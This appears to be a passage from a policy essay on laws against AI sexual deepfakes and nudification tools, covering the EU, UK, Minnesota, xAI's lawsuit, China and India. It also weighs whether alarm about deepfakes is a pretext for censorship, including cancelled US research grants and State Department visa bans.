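The controls legislators have adopted are narrower than a licence. Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without explicit consent. It also bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

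The EU ban on AI nudification apps also covers AI systems that aren't marketed for making nude images of people. According to Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, companies may not sell AI systems in the EU without adequate safeguards against such images, for example abuse detection. General image generators therefore need these safeguards too. The AI Act exempts much free and open-source software from its duties but not from its bans, so a developer who gives away a generator with no safeguards could also be liable. The ban does control how companies build AI, but only for one kind of output that few people would defend, and its consent clause leaves adults free to make such pictures of themselves.

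In Britain, ministers announced in December 2025 that they would make it a criminal offence to create or supply nudification tools. England's children's commissioner had asked for a ban that April, months before users of X could ask Grok to undress a stranger. In January 2026 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said the ban would go into the government's Crime and Policing Bill and would target tools designed to make intimate images without consent. That wording is easier on companies like xAI than the EU's wording, because a general image generator is not designed for that purpose, even if people misuse it.

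Minnesota's ban is the broadest, applying to anyone who owns or controls a website, app or program. The Minnesota Legislature's *CHAPTER 72--H.F.No. 1606* forbids them to let a user alter or generate a picture so that it realistically shows an "intimate part" of an identifiable person that the original did not show. Advertising such a service is also illegal. The victim can sue for up to three times the damage suffered, and the state can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use.

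The law exempts software that requires substantial technical or artistic skill, which protects Photoshop. It may also protect some open models that are hard enough to use, but the exemption depends on the skill that goes into shaping the picture, not into installing the program. An app that wraps an open model in a single button would not qualify.

| | Does the subject's consent make the image lawful? | Does it matter what the company knew or did? | Maximum penalty |
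|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, if explicit | Yes: adequate safeguards count | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| Minnesota | No | No | $500,000 for each access, download or use |
| Texas | Yes | Yes: it must know there was no consent, or fail to remove the image promptly | Damages, and possibly criminal penalties |

Minnesota's legislators were responding to a local case. In February 2026 three women told a committee that a man they had known and trusted for years had used AI to make pornographic images of them. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office describes their testimony in its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). One of them, Jessica Guistolise, said he had used a family photograph from her private Facebook account and had done the same to more than 80 other women. Another had missed two months of work and gone into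 debt. CNBC had reported in 2025 that it was not clear he had broken any law, since the women were adults and there was no sign that he had distributed the pictures. Legislators targeted the tool because a law like the Take It Down Act helps only once somebody publishes an image.

The bill dates from early 2025, before the Grok scandal, which gave its supporters a much bigger example. Of the 198 legislators who voted, one opposed it.

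### xAI's suit against Minnesota

xAI sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the law took effect. It accepted that the state could ban people from distributing sexual deepfakes of real people without consent. Its complaint was that Minnesota's law is overbroad. Levy and Ortutay (2026), in *xAI sues Minnesota over law banning AI ‘nudification’ tech*, report its main examples. The ban covers images that the person consented to, or even made of himself, and it has no safe harbour for a company that tries in good faith to prevent abuse.

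The definition of an intimate part is also a problem. Minnesota took it from its sexual assault law, where it includes the inner thigh, the buttocks and the breast "of a human being". That list makes sense for deciding whether someone touched a victim, but applied to pictures, it could cover an image Grok makes of a man shirtless on a beach at his own request. TechSpot reports xAI's calculation that 100,000 such images could cost a company $50 billion.

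The state's lawyers replied that the law regulates a tool, not speech. They argued that Grok's ability to undress people in images is a function, like a lock pick's ability to open a bookshop, and that the company expresses nothing when a user asks for a picture. They also argued that xAI could not argue on its users' behalf, because it says it already forbids them to make these images and has sued some who made them.

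The second argument is clever but seems unfair to a user who wants the shirtless picture, since he and xAI have the same interest. The first argument goes too far. Cameras and printing presses are tools too, and in 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. The state answers that the newspaper in that case was itself speaking. If that distinction holds, a government could restrict any creative software by aiming the law at the maker instead of the artist. A court could uphold the ban on narrower grounds, for instance that most of the images it blocks are not protected speech.

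The company's strongest argument may be against the strict liability in Minnesota's law, which makes a company liable for a forbidden image even if it did not know about the image and had tried to prevent it. In 1959 the Supreme Court overturned a Los Angeles bookseller's conviction for having an obscene book in his shop, because the law did not require proof that he knew what the book contained. The justices reasoned that such a law would lead booksellers to stock only books they had read, so the public would lose access to lawful books as well. Jeff Kosseff, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks the case could help settle this question for AI (Kosseff (2026), in *Musk’s Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI’s First Amendment*).

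Still, there is a decent argument for strict liability. The anti-rape charity RAINN told legislators that more than half of victims don't know who made the images. The company is therefore often the only party victims can sue, and they have no way to find out what its staff knew. But Minnesota could have kept that advantage and still added an exception for consent, as the EU did, while barely disadvantaging victims. It could also have given companies credit for effective safeguards.

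Judge Donovan Frank refused xAI an emergency order on 31 July, mainly because the company had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the bill. On 4 September he refused a longer-lasting injunction, writing that the balance of harms "tips steeply in favor of the State". AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* notes that he didn't discuss whether the law was constitutional. A few days later he declined to suspend the law during the appeal (Miller, 2026, *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI 'nudify' law during appeal*).

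On 2 October the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, suspended Minnesota's ban on AI nudification while xAI appeals (MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026)). The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). Judges usually grant such an order only if they think the challenger has a reasonable chance of winning, so it is a bad sign for Minnesota. Nobody outside the court knows which argument persuaded them. The appeal was still pending when Kosseff wrote about it on 4 November.

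The law was therefore in force for two months. *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reports that xAI had altered Grok in the state before the September ruling, and the company told the court it would suspend features for users there (MPR News, *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection*, 2026). The law evidently got a powerful company to act within weeks. If the suspended features had lawful uses, as image editing plainly does, people in Minnesota lost some of those too, which is the same effect that worried the justices in 1959.

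On 18 August the US Justice Department filed a statement arguing that Minnesota's law goes further than federal law and warning that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). The department did not take a position on the injunction.

### Has any country licensed models because of deepfakes?

China has something close to licensing. Companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public must register with the Cyberspace Administration if the service could influence public opinion, and officials test a model before it can launch. By the end of 2024 they had registered 302 services. Deepfakes played a part in the system's development, because the deep synthesis rules of January 2023 required makers of face-swapping and voice-cloning services to register their algorithms. But the government had already created the registry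 in 2022 for recommendation algorithms, such as those that select news feed items, and it extended the system to chatbots in August 2023. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials were asking models long lists of questions, many about political topics and Xi Jinping, which suggests the tests were aimed more at political speech than at deepfakes.

Registration also applies to public services, not to publishing a model for others to download. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are among the most important publishers of open models. So China, which has the strictest entry rules, has not restricted open release in the way that critics of licensing in America fear.

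Events in India came closer to confirming the critics' suspicion. On 1 March 2024 its IT ministry told platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-tested" or unreliable AI models to Indian users. The advisory followed up one from December 2023 about deepfakes, and it also required labels on synthetic media. The immediate trigger seems to have been an answer that Google's Gemini chatbot gave a week earlier to a question about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, after which a junior minister accused Google of breaking the law. Start-up founders and investors protested against the permission rule, the minister said it was meant only for large platforms, and on 15 March the ministry withdrew it but kept the labels. This is the best case for the strong claim as applied to AI models, but the permission rule lasted only two weeks and the advisory's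 legal force was doubtful.

In the United States, fakes of Joe Biden helped persuade him that AI needed rules. An aide told the Associated Press in 2023 that Biden had seen AI images of himself and his dog and had heard how easily software could clone a voice. His executive order that October required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. The stated reason was the danger of biological, nuclear and cyber weapons, and the only measure on deepfakes was a request for guidance on watermarks. Developers did not need permission to release a model, and Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

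In Britain, the Labour Party used a single sentence of its 2024 manifesto to promise binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful AI models and a ban on creating sexually explicit deepfakes. Parliament passed the deepfake ban in 2025, but the promised bill on powerful models had still not appeared by the end of that year.

Laws against deepfakes may have made broader controls less likely. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 twelve days after he signed California's election deepfake laws. When he announced the veto, his office pointed to the 17 other AI bills he had signed in the previous month, several of them on deepfakes. The EU made a similar trade in 2026, when the amendment that banned nudification tools also postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, in some cases until August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

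## Who gains from calling the alarm a pretext?

Calling the alarm a pretext benefits technology companies, politicians who use AI fakes in their own campaigns, and websites that lost advertising after being listed as sources of disinformation. Others profit from the alarm, above all companies that sell deepfake detection and the owners of famous voices. Since 2025 the US government has also backed the charge of censorship. Citing free speech, officials have cancelled research on detecting deepfakes and barred the leaders of a German group that helps victims of online abuse from entering the country.

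### People who gain if the alarm is dismissed

A company that makes or hosts deepfakes saves money if legislators decide the harm is exaggerated. xAI's suit against Minnesota includes a hypothetical $50 billion penalty under a single law. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which would have threatened many deepfake laws. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to agree. Senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, after Marsha Blackburn and others objected that it could undo laws such as Tennessee's protection of singers against voice cloning. Unlike Musk, the industry mainly argued that a patchwork of state rules would slow it down.

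In 2023 X also sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, the group that later counted Grok's sexualised images, and said the centre's reports on hate speech had cost it tens of millions of dollars in advertising. The judge who dismissed the suit in March 2024 wrote that it was about "punishing the Defendants for their speech". The suit makes it harder to believe that Musk's complaint about censorship is a matter of principle. But X has also challenged India's Sahyog portal in court, when it could have complied quietly.

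Politicians who use synthetic media have an interest in keeping it unregulated. In 2024 the Democratic head of the Federal Communications Commission proposed requiring broadcasters to disclose AI in political advertisements. Brendan Carr, a Republican commissioner, opposed the plan as unlawful and too close to an election, and the commission had not adopted it when he became chairman in January 2025. That October the Senate Republicans' campaign committee published a video in which an AI copy of Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, spoke words he had said to a reporter for a written article. Democratic Governor Newsom's press office has also posted AI pictures mocking Trump, while California defends its law on election deepfakes.

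According to The Right Scoop's *Judge Boasberg BLOCKS Trump visa policy* (2026), lists of supposed right-wing disinformation sites cost conservative publishers "lots of money in ad revenue", and Google banned The Right Scoop from its advertising system. The site therefore has a financial reason to call such lists censorship. Its complaint may also be fair, since wrongly listed publishers lose money too.

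### People who gain from the alarm

Onfido, which produced the 3,000% figure for deepfake fraud, and Deeptrace, which made the 2019 count of deepfake videos, both sold protection against deepfakes. The heads of Reality Defender and Deep Media, which sell detection software, also testified at a Senate hearing on election deepfakes in April 2024. Two weeks later Robert Kyncl, the head of Warner Music, supported the NO FAKES Act at another hearing. The film studios' representative there was more cautious, because studios want to protect their performers' likenesses but also make films about real people.

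A politician caught on tape can also gain from the alarm by claiming the recording is fake, a benefit known as the liar's dividend. So the same politician may want voters to fear deepfakes when a recording embarrasses him and to dismiss that fear when his own campaign makes a deepfake.

### The cancelled research grants

On 20 January 2025 Trump signed an executive order that described the previous government's work against misinformation as pressure on platforms to suppress speech. That April the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the research at American universities, changed its priorities to match. It says it will not support research on combating misinformation that "could be used to infringe on the constitutionally protected speech rights" of Americans (NSF, 2025).

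A leaked spreadsheet listed about 430 cancelled National Science Foundation (NSF) grants worth $328 million, some of them for detecting deepfakes, according to Nextgov/FCW's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education* (2025). Myers (2025), in *Trump Administration Cancels Scores of Grants to Study Online Misinformation*, describes one at the Rochester Institute of Technology for a tool to detect photographs and videos fabricated with AI. By mid-May NSF had cancelled more than 1,400 grants worth over $1 billion. Most concerned diversity and inclusion, so deepfake research was a small part of the total.

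Officials at NSF, the Pentagon and the National Institutes of Health argued that the research had led to censorship of conservatives. Myers reports that there is no evidence any of the studies did so, and that none of the grant summaries The New York Times reviewed called for censoring content. Marshall Van Alstyne, an economist at Boston University, lost a grant to study ways of encouraging people to check the sources of their posts. Eric Wustrow, an engineer in Colorado, lost one for research on evading censorship in China, and wondered whether officials had simply reacted to the word "censorship". NSF refused to hear appeals. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ordered it to restore some of the grants. Two of the restored grants were among 18 suspended at Berkeley in April 2026, according to Grant Witness (2026), which tracks the cuts.

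In April 2025 Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, set out the government's wider argument in *To Protect Free Speech, The Censorship-Industrial Complex Must Be Dismantled* (Rubio, 2025). He accused earlier officials of turning the government against ordinary Americans' speech. Two weeks earlier Nina Jankowicz, whose group, the American Sunlight Project, found sexual deepfakes of members of Congress, had told a House committee that the censorship-industrial complex was "a fiction" (Jankowicz (2025), in *Statement of Nina Jankowicz*). The best evidence on Rubio's side concerns the White House rather than university researchers. In August 2024 Mark Zuckerberg wrote to Congress that Biden's officials had pressed Meta for months to remove posts about Covid-19, including satire.

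A deepfake detector can become part of a censorship system. In India, platforms have to check whether uploads are synthetic. But research makes detectors more accurate, and in a system like India's, most errors affect genuine recordings. A good detector can also help show that a video is genuine when a politician has dismissed it as AI-generated. Cancelling the Rochester grant did not stop governments from requiring detection, and it removed one chance to make detection less harmful.

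Nobody has shown that Musk chose which grants to cancel. Several people told Nextgov/FCW that the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting team he was then promoting, drove the cuts, and his companies would benefit if fewer people studied deepfakes. But the cuts also cancelled studies of diversity in engineering, and his companies had nothing obvious to gain from that. Accusing him on this evidence would repeat his own mistake about Ofcom.

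### The visa bans

In May 2025 Rubio announced visa restrictions on foreign officials who censor Americans, complaining of "flagrant censorship actions" by officials who had no authority over Americans (Rubio, 2025). The State Department first used the policy in July, against a Brazilian supreme court judge and several of his colleagues.

On 23 December it barred five Europeans, only one of whom had held public office. Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner, had warned Musk about harmful content before Musk's online interview with Trump in 2024. Imran Ahmed runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, and Clare Melford runs the Global Disinformation Index, which rated news sites for the risk of disinformation. Josephine Ballon and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg lead HateAid, a Berlin non-profit that counsels people who face abuse online and helps pay their legal costs.

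Rubio said that "ideologues in Europe" had organised to make American platforms punish opinions they opposed (Hussein (2025), in *U.S. bars five Europeans it says pressured tech firms*). The State Department accused HateAid of helping to enforce the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, according to Fortune (2025). Ballon and von Hodenberg replied that the government was using accusations of censorship to silence human rights defenders. HateAid (2025) also alleged that Meta and X had influenced American policy on the EU's law, but offered no evidence about the bans themselves. Breton pointed out that all 27 EU countries had voted for the law. Ahmed, a lawful permanent resident who faced deportation, sued, and on Christmas Day a judge blocked his detention (JURIST, *US federal judge blocks deportation bid against online disinformation researcher Imran Ahmed*, 2025). He linked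 the ban to pressure from groups like his on AI and social media companies, according to Common Dreams.

His centre published its count of Grok's sexualised images a month after the ban, so the count can't have provoked it. The immediate cause seems to have been the European Commission's decision on 5 December to fine X about $140 million. The fine was for breaking transparency rules, not for leaving posts up, but Rubio called it an attack on the American people.

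Judge James Boasberg of the US District Court for the District of Columbia suspended the policy on 14 July in *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026). The coalition has about 500 members in 47 countries. Some of its foreign members had narrowed their research or stopped speaking in public for fear of losing their visas. J. Nathan Matias, who had argued alongside Orben that companies withhold the data researchers need, filed a statement supporting the coalition.

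Government lawyers told Boasberg that the policy covered only people who helped foreign governments censor, so people who merely argued for more moderation had nothing to fear. When he asked how that was consistent with Rubio barring private researchers and campaigners, they could not explain it. He concluded that the policy probably violated the First Amendment because the government "presses its enforcement thumb against one side of the scale". People who wanted platforms to remove less had no comparable reason to worry. He accepted that the government could act against foreign officials who use state power to suppress Americans' speech.

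In December 2025 the department had also cabled its consulates about H-1B visas, which technology companies use to hire skilled foreigners. It told officers to look for applicants who had worked in fact-checking, content moderation, "compliance, and trust and safety", and to try to refuse them. Trust and safety teams take down fake nudes and images of child abuse. Congress had passed the Take It Down Act that spring, and from May 2026 platforms needed such staff to meet its 48-hour takedown deadline.

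The suspension is temporary and did not decide any individual's case. According to the Knight Institute's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026), the coalition has since asked Boasberg to clarify his order, and he partly granted the request and called for further written arguments.

### What a motive can show

A warning from someone who stands to gain from it is weak evidence of a threat, but it isn't evidence that the threat is false. In an invented example, a company that sells detectors would announce a growing threat 95% of the time if the threat were growing and 90% of the time if it weren't. Someone who put the chances at 50% before the announcement should put them at about 51% afterwards. An agency with nothing to sell would raise the alarm 80% of the time if the threat were growing and only 10% of the time if it weren't, so its warning should move the same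 person from 50% to about 89%.

Musk, too, would probably have complained of censorship whether British ministers wanted to protect women or to control X, so his complaint is almost no evidence of their motive.

Claims deserve more weight when they go against the speaker's interests or usual opinions. The Center for Democracy and Technology, which usually defends free expression, made such a claim in its survey of deepfakes in schools, and the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative did so when it criticised the Take It Down Act's removal procedure.

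Motives matter least when anyone can check the evidence. Onfido's 3,000% figure would be just as misleading if a charity had published it.

Good motives don't protect a law from misuse either. The ministers behind the Cinematograph Act sincerely wanted to prevent fires, but local councils used it to censor films. A legislator who wants to help deepfake victims should expect someone less scrupulous to hold the same power one day.

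A claim of pretext also has to be testable. If Ofcom had blocked X in January, Musk's supporters could have called that censorship. When Ofcom took its time, they could say it was holding a threat over the company. Because the accusation fits both outcomes, neither can test it. A better version would predict, for instance, that Ofcom would use the Grok case to demand the removal of political posts. So far Ofcom has confined the case to illegal content, which counts against that prediction.

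### Barber on the two dangers

The philosopher Alex Barber argues in *Freedom of expression meets deepfakes* (2023) that governments can exploit panic about deepfakes to suppress too much speech, and that other people can appeal insincerely to free expression to keep polluting public information.

Barber argues that deepfakes can deserve protection even though they are fake. The Brazilian comedian Bruno Sartori uses them to mock anti-democratic politicians, and he knows that his enemies would like to confuse his work with malicious fakes so that they can shut it down. Barber also opposes a narrower rule that would protect openly fake deepfakes but let governments suppress those meant to pass as real. Officials would have to tell a hidden fake from a genuine recording, and if detection failed, they might decide based on whether they trusted the politician in it. Openly staged videos can also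 be mistaken for real ones as they spread. People shared a staged child kidnapping from a Pakistani educational film as if it were real, and several people died in the riots that followed.

His own answer is that deepfakes raise no new problem for free expression. Democracies already limit fraud, defamation and harassment, and they can apply the same limits when someone uses AI. Fisher, Howard and Kira (2024) reach a similar conclusion about platforms in *Moderating Synthetic Content*. They think platforms should remove content because it is harmful, not because a machine made it.

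This suggests testing a law by asking whether we would accept the same rule for fakes made without AI. The Take It Down Act passes because it covers both real and synthetic images. South Korea's pre-election ban on realistic AI campaign material fails because it forbids even labelled videos of consenting candidates. But the test misses laws that overreach in every medium, such as India's three-hour limit. Barber's argument is also weaker when applied to signing. He suggests registers of images' origins as one remedy, but doesn't discuss whether they could expose a photographer.

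### Signs of a pretext

Some evidence can distinguish a pretext from a clumsy but honest law.

A measure that expands after public comment is suspicious, especially if the new part has little to do with the stated harm. India's final rules expanded this way. Rubio's policy also expanded, from foreign officials in May to fact-checkers and permanent residents in December. Legislators often add provisions for innocent reasons, so an addition should be judged by whether the original harm can explain it.

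When lawmakers refuse a safeguard, it is a stronger sign of pretext if the safeguard would not have harmed victims. California could have exempted obvious satire without weakening its protection against fakes that deceive voters. The lack of a counter-notice process in the Take It Down Act is more ambiguous, because victims' advocates feared that counter-notices would alert abusers.

To show selective enforcement, critics need to compare the people punished with others who did the same thing and went unpunished, since one side may be targeted more because it offends more. In India, officials from rival parties used the same removal power, which suggests there was no single plan.

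Internal documents are the best evidence, but they rarely become public. In the visa case, the lawsuit produced an internal memorandum, and the press obtained the cable. The Washington Post also reported that the State Department had examined whether European governments were using the Digital Services Act to censor online content and found no evidence of it. Boasberg cited that assessment, though he said his ruling did not depend on it. No comparable documents have emerged about India's rules, so the suspicion remains unproven. But their absence counts little in the government's favor, because it publishes none of its removal orders.

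| Measure | Did it grow after officials announced it? | Does it lack an obvious safeguard? | Is enforcement one-sided? | Is there evidence of what officials wanted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India's rules, 2026 | Yes: a three-hour limit for all unlawful content | Yes: no outside check before removal | Unclear: several parties used the power | None published |
| California's AB 2839, 2024 | Kohls's lawyers say a notice replaced the satire exemption | Yes: satire needed a large notice | No record: in force for 15 days | Newsom's post about the Harris parody |
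| Take It Down Act, US, 2025 | No sign of it | Yes, though victims' advocates give a reason | No sign so far | Trump's remark that he would use it himself |
| Visa policy on "censorship", US, 2025 | Yes: from foreign officials to content moderators | Yes: Ahmed got no notice before the finding against him | Yes: only people who favour more moderation | Yes: a memorandum, a cable and a reported assessment |

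The visa policy shows more of these signs than any of the three deepfake laws. Rubio and his officials may sincerely believe that content moderation is censorship, and if so their real motive was close to their stated one. But they told the court that the policy concerned foreign governments, and then could not connect Ballon and von Hodenberg to any foreign government.
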